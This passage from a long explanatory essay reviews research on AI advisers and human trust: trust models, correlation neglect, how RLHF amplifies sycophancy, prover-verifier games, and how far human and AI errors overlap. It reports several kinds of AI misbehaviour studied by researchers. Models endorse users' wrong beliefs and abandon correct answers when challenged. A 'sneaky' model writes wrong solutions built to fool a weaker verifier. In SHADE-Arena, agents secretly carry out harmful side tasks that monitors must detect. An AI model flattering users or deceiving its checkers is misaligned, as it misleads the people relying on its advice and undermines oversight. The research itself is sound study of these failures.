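| Two models with a switch | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the standard model and 6% (4.2 percentage points) over the single model trained for the joint result.

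The model trained only to match people left the simulated person worse off than with no advice. The model trained to help unsure people was almost 9 points less accurate than the standard model, yet gave a slightly better joint result. This fits the claim that an adviser's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness.

The pair's success is harder to interpret. With its advice, the person did better than alone but worse than if they had copied its every answer, since the pair was right 82.6% of the time by itself. The result therefore falls short of complementarity, which two of the less accurate advisers did achieve. The researchers had stopped training the models early, at roughly human accuracy, to leave the person something to contribute. But two such models with a switch made a much more accurate adviser than the standard model, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain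 came from trust and how much from accuracy.

### Does trust form this way?

Because the simulated person obeyed the rule, these results can't show that real people do. Amin, Yin and Khanna base the rule on earlier experiments, including one that Lu and Yin published in 2021 on people who get little feedback about a model's performance. They infer from these experiments that contradiction damages trust most where people feel confident. This inference is plausible, but it doesn't establish that reliance falls one for one with contradiction.

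An experiment with a different purpose provides a rough check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answers to argue for. The first four discussions covered questions the student had felt very confident about, and GPT-4.5 contradicted the student on two of them. The fifth covered a question the student had felt unsure about, and GPT-4.5 always disagreed.

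The rule predicts that students would follow the model on the fifth question half the time. Without feedback on their answers, they adopted the model's answer about 89% of the time, whether it had been right on all, half or none of the earlier questions. With feedback, they adopted it 95%, 80% and 61% of the time respectively. The rate of contradiction was the same in every group, so it can't explain these differences. The rate may still matter, since Jones and colleagues didn't vary it, and a model that argues for its answer is likely to be more persuasive than one that only gives an answer.

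The other half of the rule, that confident people keep their own answers, also looks too strong. In a later experiment, the model argued against correct answers that students felt about 95% sure of. After a conversation, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after a one-line hint without reasons. Confidence does protect people somewhat, since more confident students in the earlier experiments were harder to persuade. The assumption is therefore more accurate for a program that marks spots on a mammogram than for a chatbot that argues.

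Some contradictions put people off more than others. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested this with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, using three advisers built for each participant from a questionnaire about their values. A dilemma might be whether to accept a promotion that leaves less time for one's children. An adviser could recommend the promotion to a participant who put family first, on the grounds that the money would help the children.

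In 40% of cases, participants chose an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. That was 8 to 10 percentage points more often than they chose either an adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision or one that matched only the decision. Participants were choosing whom to ask, not whether to follow the advice, but a model that counts only matching answers would miss this preference for shared reasons.

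### Agreeing with someone who is confidently wrong

The matching model learns to repeat people's confident answers, including the wrong ones. In the theory, this does no harm because a confident person would have ignored a correction anyway. But if confident people sometimes accept corrections, agreeing with their wrong answers leaves some mistakes in place that a correction would have fixed.

Suppose confident and unsure cases are equally common. Each time adviser A contradicts the person on a confident case, the person makes an average of 0.4 extra errors on unsure cases, because they follow the adviser less often. Correcting a confident mistake therefore reduces total errors only if the person accepts the correction more than 40% of the time. The students' rate of giving up correct answers was 42% after a conversation, just above that threshold, and 17% after a hint, well below it. The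 rates for true corrections may differ. A confident mistake may also do more harm than an unsure one, as when a radiologist confidently clears a scan that shows cancer.

This calculation still assumes that every contradiction reduces trust. When students in the study by Jones and colleagues got feedback, the consistently correct model became more persuasive over the first four questions, and its success rate when it disagreed with them rose from 80% to 95%. If people soon learn who was right, correcting them can build trust, and the case for agreeing with their mistakes largely disappears. The case is stronger when people learn the truth late or never, but that is also when an adviser that confirms mistakes is hardest to catch.

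An AI that agrees with a person's wrong answer can also keep that person from accepting correct advice from elsewhere. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that consulted two AIs in a question-answering game. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt correct advice, but they missed 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer.

Switching models also raises a problem of honesty. A radiologist who clears a scan and sees the AI do the same will probably take this as a second reading. But if the switch has chosen the matching model, the AI's answer is closer to a prediction of what the radiologist would say. The developer could disclose this, but then the radiologist would presumably trust the agreement less. Wolczynski and colleagues allow the AI to stay silent, which is a more honest way to avoid an unwelcome contradiction, although a user might mistake silence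 for agreement.

An adviser can often agree with a person without copying them. If a person and an AI are each right on 95% of the person's confident yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on only 9.5% of those cases. An accurate adviser would then keep about as much trust as adviser B, and it would be right half the time when it contradicted the person. The conflict between accuracy and trust is serious mainly where people are often confident and wrong.

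### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who listens can still combine the advice badly. Correlation neglect means treating sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what this does to someone with an AI adviser. (Saurabh Amin, the first author, is not the Hasan Amin who worked on the trust model.)

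They give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive verdict means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent positive verdicts mean an 83.1% chance. But if the AI's verdict is positive only because it relied on the same test result as the doctor, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the verdicts as independent will believe it is 83.1%.

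In the main model, the person and the AI estimate a quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let H and A be the amounts of evidence held by the person and the AI, and let B be what everyone knows beforehand. The technical measure of evidence is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The person weights each source by its amount of evidence, which would be correct if the clues were separate. The expected squared error is

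1/T + 2λA/T², where T = B + H + A

The first term is the error the person would have if all the clues were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap. The table sets B and H to 1 and the overlap to 60%.

| AI's evidence (A) | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
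| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who ignores the overlap between their own clues and the AI's does slightly worse with the weak AI's advice than without it, because the few new clues don't make up for counting the shared ones twice. When the AI has as much evidence as the person, the two together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. The strongest AI does better alone than with the person. Someone who allowed for the overlap would benefit from the advice in all three cases, so the failures come from how the person uses the advice.

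As overlap grows, the range of AI ability that allows complementarity shrinks from both ends. With the same B and H, the range is as follows.

| Overlap | Weakest AI that helps the person | AI strong enough to do better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any | 5.74 |
| 25% | Any | 2.56 |
| 50% | Any | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | No range remains | No range remains |

Up to an overlap (λ) of 50%, even a weak AI helps. Above that, the AI needs at least (B + H)(2λ − 1) units of evidence to help. The range of AI evidence that helps disappears when the overlap reaches ½ + H/(2(B + H)), which is 75% here. Beyond that point, the better of the person and the AI should decide alone.

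A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what a person already knows. If a doctor knows 60% of the clues in a set of medical records, and an AI learns more clues at random from those records, the doctor will still know about 60% of the AI's clues. As the AI gains evidence, it will eventually do better alone than the doctor does with its advice, because the doctor double counts the clues they share. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to predict what people miss, and that interfaces could help people separate new evidence from what they already know. The overlap also changes if the AI gets access to a new source, such as another kind of sensor.

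This is an argument for giving the adviser different information, and it seems to conflict with the advice to build trust through agreement. But two parties can reach the same answer from separate evidence, and then their agreement is a good reason for confidence. The matching model in the trust theory, however, learned its answers from people's own, so its agreement may add almost no new evidence, and someone prone to correlation neglect would become more confident without good reason.

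The same group has since tested whether people neglect correlation this badly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds a number for trust, which scales the weight a person gives to the AI. The researchers applied it to data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Advice raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%.

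The data rule out complete correlation neglect, though they don't show how much overlap people allow for. The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The workers' main mistake was giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In the extended model, distrust partly protects people who ignore overlap. A weak AI can harm them once the overlap passes 50% if they trust it fully, but only once it passes about 86% at the workers' level of trust.

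Low trust reduced workers' accuracy with the stronger AI. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while workers who had its advice were right 85.1% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose the likelier answer whenever a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning.

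## What training on human judgment does to a model's advice

The matching model in the trust theory learned to give the same answers as people, including their mistakes. Developers rarely train real advisers that way. They combine several methods, only some of which reward a model for pleasing people.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, most of which people wrote. The result is called a base model. Early research concentrated on the errors models pick up from this text. TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, measures how often models repeat popular falsehoods. But the text usually contains corrections too, so a base model can produce either the falsehood or the correction, and later training (post-training) affects which one a user gets.

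Post-training usually starts with demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to copy. RLHF then uses comparisons. Raters choose between two answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

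Suppose a user is sure that antibiotics will cure a cold and asks which one to take. Answer A recommends an antibiotic. Answer B explains that antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score will be 0.41 higher than B's. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to

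original probability × e^(k × score)

where k measures how hard the training pushes. Here is how often a model that originally gave answer A 30% of the time would give it afterwards.

| Strength of training (k) | If 60% of raters prefer A | If 60% of raters prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

When a modest majority of raters prefers one kind of answer, the trained model can come to give that kind almost every time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common variant of this training, trains the model directly on raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model.

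In reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes, a program checks the model's final answer, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution. The model gets a reward if the answer is right, regardless of what people would think of its reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, describe this as the main training for reasoning traces, the text that reasoning models write before they answer.

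Today's advisers mix these methods. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers published every stage of training. After pretraining on about six trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the reasoning version learned to copy 2.3 million worked examples, then trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts with checkable rewards. Two other AI models wrote all the worked examples, so a model trained this way only partly imitates human judgment.

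### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes when the user needs correcting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested whether reward models, which score answers by predicted human approval, encourage it. The researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

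Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason is worse for an adviser, because training then rewards errors that users can't catch. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is greatest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. They also calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the antibiotics example, it would subtract 0.41 from answer A's score, which would keep A at 30%. But whoever applies the correction must first know that the user is wrong.

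Raters seem to have only a weak preference for agreeable answers in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to examine 41,783 examples from three sets of human comparisons. In tests, the grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. For each set, the table shows the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

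| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the raters' preference is for answers that agree with people who are right. The data sets differ on invalid moral claims, perhaps because their raters had different tasks. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

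Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge. Grading instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that de-emphasized them.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy appears during training. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five families, ranging from base models to released ones, and found two habits with different origins.

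The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Base models already do this, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training changed how strongly models defer but barely changed which sources they defer to most.

The second habit is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and 6% to 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user instead suggested a different answer, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

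Human approval isn't the only cause of models giving in. Tülu 3 models were most likely to give in after being trained to copy demonstrations, and preference training made them less likely to. OLMo 2 models became more likely to give in at every stage of training. All of these models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so models that reason first may behave differently.

A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis before asking for the adviser's opinion therefore does not get an independent second opinion. Asking before revealing the suspicion helps, but only if the adviser has little other information about the doctor's views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

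### Familiar answers and lost variety

Raters also prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and explain it with findings in psychology that people like what they can process easily. They tested for it in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave its wording a higher probability.

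*Verbalized Sampling* models the score as an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. It estimates α at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. Putting this score into the RLHF formula raises the original probabilities of equally good answers to the power 1 + αk. Suppose a model gives three equally good explanations for a patient's symptoms, offering the most familiar one 50% of the time and the others 30% and 20%. If αk is 2, training changes these shares to 78%, 17% and 5%.

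Developers can also lose unusual judgments when they combine ratings. If one rater in five knows why a popular answer is wrong, a majority vote discards that knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that such disagreement is valuable on complex factual tasks as well as political ones.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety post-training removes by having Olmo 3 models answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task, and comparing the answers' meanings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

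| Version | After demonstrations | After preference pairs | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Ordinary chat version | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Checkable rewards only | – | – | 93% |

Training on demonstrations reduced the variety of answers more than training on preference pairs did, especially in the reasoning version, whose demonstrations came from only two AI models. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on demonstrations can leave a model's answers either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

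Some of the lost variety was worthless because it was variety among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Most of the loss on the instruction-following test was therefore a narrowing of acceptable answers.

Different models may also converge on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to 25 leading models, 50 times each. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity. One model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82.

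Those figures overstate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither study asked people for their own answers, so we can't tell whether people would have been more original.

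Varied answers, whether from one model or several, aren't necessarily different from what people would say. But an idea the user would never have had is likely to be among a model's rarer answers, so training that removes those answers makes the user less likely to see it. As different models' answers become more alike, asking a second AI also becomes less useful.

### What approval training improves

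A base model is a poor adviser because it may continue a question instead of answering it. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The RLHF models also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. This training matters most where no program can check the answer, as with Carlsmith's concepts of honesty and manipulation.

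The Olmo 3 models show both the benefit and the drawback. An AI judge preferred stories from both fully trained versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories were about 63% less varied. The versions trained only on checkable rewards kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of the comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward for good writing.

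The loss of variety may not matter to a user who wants one competent story or a clear explanation of a diagnosis, but it matters more to a scientist who wants hypotheses nobody has considered.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

People can use an unfamiliar answer more safely if they can check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. The training repeats two steps:

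1. The small model, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that do so.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so the same trick is less likely to work again. The tricks become subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied by five both times and got 75, with no mistake in the arithmetic.

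For comparison, the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones.

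With the verifier, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately at the end of training as at the start. But the model's accuracy rose only half as much as when it was trained for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its final accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model that didn't have to convince a checker. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

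The method depends on rewarding correctness as well as persuasion. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for convincing the verifier, it could learn to fool the smaller verifiers while getting fewer than 20% of its answers right. Several rounds of training made the verifiers harder to fool. RLHF could similarly teach a model to fool its raters if they can't tell whether an answer is correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, which rules out most long-range forecasts and moral questions.

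Kim and Lee found a way to make a model's solutions checkable with almost no loss of accuracy, at least with small models. They trained one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

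An adviser could use this approach to reason in an unfamiliar way and then justify its answer in familiar terms. A reader could use the justification to check the answer, but not to learn how the first model found it. That is enough for a proof, which can be checked line by line. It is less useful for a diagnosis, because a doctor may need to know whether the model relied on a scar or a faulty image.

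### Do reasoning models stay readable?

Roytburg and colleagues tested the readability of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. They gave the first part of each trace to small models and checked whether they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the small models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness.

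But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both right 70% of the time, ranked first and third, so an accurate model can still write helpful traces. Their traces were long and repetitive, which might hinder a human reader more than a small model. The 12 models also differ in many ways besides their training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much outcome rewards affect readability.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) tests this more directly by training the same model in different ways. It reports that rewarding only correct answers lowered the legibility score given by an AI grader by 2.1 points. Rewarding faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasoning leads to the answer, raised the score by 1.5 points. The 2.1-point drop is mild compared with the unintelligible solutions in the school mathematics experiment.

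Readable reasons may still not be the ones that produced the answer. One test is to stop a model from writing them and see whether its answers change. When Karouzos and colleagues did this with the reasoning version of Olmo 3, accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on harder geometry. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model had never trained to answer without reasoning, but the written reasoning did contribute to its answers on those problems. The quality of answers to general open-ended requests hardly changed, so the written reasons may have had little effect on them.

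Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, a particular reason in it may not. Users of commercial models often can't check this, because several companies release only summaries of that reasoning, as Roytburg and colleagues note. An easy-to-follow summary can still leave out the step that decided the answer.

### Reasoning or presentation?

If approval training changes only how a model presents its conclusions, a better prompt should bring the unusual ones back, and to some extent it does. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) similarly reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favors predictable writing when judging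 other texts.

Results on school mathematics are similar. With one attempt per problem, the Olmo 3 base model got 56% right and the reasoning version got 93%. But with 16 attempts per problem, every version found a correct answer to 94 to 97% of them. Post-training made the model much more reliable but added little to the set of problems it could solve.

Other effects change the advice itself, as when a model drops a correct answer because the user objects, regardless of what it still computes internally. Yao and colleagues also found that post-training greatly increased models' preference for their first-choice answer over the runner-up, while accuracy on most tests changed by only a few points. This stronger preference makes both right and wrong answers harder to change.

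Approval training therefore seems to change which answers a model gives more than which answers it can produce. The evidence is indirect, because most of these comparisons cover all of post-training, and none traces a model's internal steps before and after approval training alone. A developer may be able to recover a suppressed answer with a new prompt, but that is less help to a radiologist who never hears about a faint mark the model could have pointed out.

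## Measurements of how far human and AI errors overlap

Researchers find out how many of a person's mistakes an adviser could correct by having people and an AI answer the same questions separately, then sorting the questions by who was right. Shi and colleagues did this for 3,957 questions about AI safety, comparing the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with committees of three people.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
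|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The AI's advice could help people on the 15.5% of questions that only the AI got right. On the 12.7% that only people got right, the AI could mislead them, or they could correct it. Both were wrong on 22.0%, so the oracle ceiling, the accuracy from always choosing the correct answer when either gave it, is 78.0%.

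If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13.0% of the questions. The actual figure is 9.0 percentage points higher. With the two accuracies fixed, each extra point of shared error takes one point from each of the two groups of questions that only one side got right. The correlation between the errors is 0.39, which is the excess divided by the product of the two standard deviations (counting an error as 1 and a right answer as 0).

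The share of questions on which the person and the AI are both right or both wrong is a simpler measure, but it rises with accuracy even when their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Here are two invented human-AI pairs answering yes-or-no questions.

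| | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 50% |
| Only the person right | 9% | 10% |
| Only the AI right | 9% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 30% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 80% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.58 |
| Share of the person's mistakes that the AI gets right | 90% | 25% |

The pairs agree about equally often, but the first AI could correct nearly all of its user's mistakes and the second only a quarter. A common remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

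adjusted agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This gives 0 for the first pair and 0.58 for the second. However, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If the answer is A and a doctor picks B while an AI picks C, both are wrong, but the doctor can tell from the disagreement that there is a mistake. Goel and colleagues therefore devised a measure, CAPA, that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each option.

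*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals use their own cases to measure how far a language model's errors overlap with doctors' errors before adopting it. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor errs on 8.0%, only the model errs on 6.0%, and both err on 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.71%, so shared errors are about twice as common as chance predicts. Yet the error correlation is only 0.10, and the model is right on most of the cases that the doctor gets wrong. Overlap is hard to measure when errors are rare. If a hospital accepted only models whose rate of shared errors was demonstrably below 1.2 times the chance rate, a model with independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

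### People and models on safety questions

Shi and colleagues drew questions from eight datasets. Some were about whether an AI's message is deceptive, others about whether a household robot should carry out an order or which of two replies a user preferred. They paid 416 people online for 35,613 judgments. Each question received three judgments made without help and three made with each of two kinds of AI help. They also asked Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each question five times and used each model's most common answer.

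On the 3,163 held-out test questions, people's errors correlated at about 0.41 with each model's, while the two models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. The oracle ceiling was 78.1% to 79.1% for people paired with a model, compared with 74.9% for the two models together. People were slightly less accurate than either model overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

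People and Sonnet differed partly in how cautious they were. Sonnet was less cautious about robot orders that named specific objects and actions. It accepted 48 unsafe orders that people correctly refused, and refused two unsafe ones that people accepted. It also accepted 15 safe orders that people refused, and refused one safe order that people accepted. Sonnet was more suspicious than people of reports by an AI trader that had received insider tips. It wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that people cleared, and caught four deceptive ones that they missed. As with mammograms, moving the cutoff between yes and no might remove much of this disagreement without changing how either side reasons.

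Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the 12.7% does not estimate how often people could correct AI in general. High scores were the most common reason for rejecting a dataset. They dropped a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code, for example, because the model scored 95.8%, which would have left people at most 4.2% of the questions to correct. The answer keys may also be wrong on up to a tenth of the questions. When the key is wrong and a person and a model both give the true answer, they appear to share an error, which inflates the correlation.

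### How help changed people's errors

In one kind of help, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini broke the question into steps and filled in those it was confident about. The table compares committees with and without help, split by whether the helping model had answered correctly on its own.

| Help | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
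|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Question broken into steps (Gemini) | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With either kind of help, people adopted more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the oracle ceiling fell by five or six percentage points, to about 72% with Sonnet and 71% with Gemini. A hospital or laboratory that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its staff had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

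In one example, people had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. All three people without help chose correctly. Gemini's steps were to decide which reply showed more empathy and which was better overall, and it had already filled in the wrong reply for both. All three people who saw those steps chose the wrong reply. The steps mostly restated the model's preference in the form of an analysis.

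These comparisons aren't randomized. Each kind of help had its own study with its own participants, and only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgments on robot orders. Still, if the assisted groups had been less able, their accuracy should have been lower whether the model was right or wrong. It was higher where the model was right and lower where the model was wrong, which suggests that the help caused the difference.

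People can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Measuring overlap on separate answers may therefore greatly underestimate it for a doctor and a model that see each other's answers.

### A wider range of tasks

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that people had less to add. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on reasoning puzzles, science questions, long stories, factual searches and the detection of deception. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, which implies that the reverse was true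 on about 28%.

The error correlation comes to about 0.29, lower than the 0.39 for Shi and colleagues' committees and Sonnet. People could still correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, because they were much less accurate, but the AI could have corrected more than half of people's mistakes. These figures are therefore discouraging for human oversight of AI but encouraging for AI advice to people.

On six of the eight datasets in the main analysis, the AI was right and the human wrong far more often than the reverse. The two exceptions both concerned deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to do something unsafe. People tended to notice when the tutor was coaxing out personal information, while GPT-5-mini tended to detect suspicious links. In the other, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent might secretly carry out a harmful task alongside its official one. People and the model disagreed on about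 60% of the transcripts.

That disagreement may be a smaller opportunity than the great one Xu and colleagues see. People were right on 42.2% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts and the model on 57.8%, while someone who called every transcript in the full set suspicious would have been right on 67%. On yes-or-no questions, two poor judges can have a high oracle ceiling, the accuracy reached by always picking whichever judge is right, just by guessing differently.

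### Deciding whom to believe

Xu and colleagues' best automatic rule for choosing between the human and AI answers scored 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone, too small a gain for a study of that size to distinguish from chance. Shi and colleagues' rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the test results. Some rules helped a little. With all the test questions pooled, the best rule for unassisted people and Sonnet scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and a ceiling of 79.1%.

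The gains are small partly because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. When one right and one wrong answer of Sonnet's are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement within the human committee is a weaker guide, at 64%. A rule fitted to Gemini's and people's confidence chose Gemini every time, so it was wrong on all 418 test questions that only the people got right.

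Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between people and the AI by subject. They turned the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found into written instructions, such as sending cases of emotional manipulation to people and sabotage of routine work to the AI. A language model that followed these instructions scored, on average, about a point below the AI alone. It gained about five points on one set of deception questions but lost about seven on cultural knowledge. The patterns didn't reliably predict who would be right on new questions, even though they had seemed to explain why people and AI disagreed.

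### Pooling doctors' and models' diagnoses

Results have been better in medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and models diagnosed the same 2,133 written cases without seeing each other's answers.

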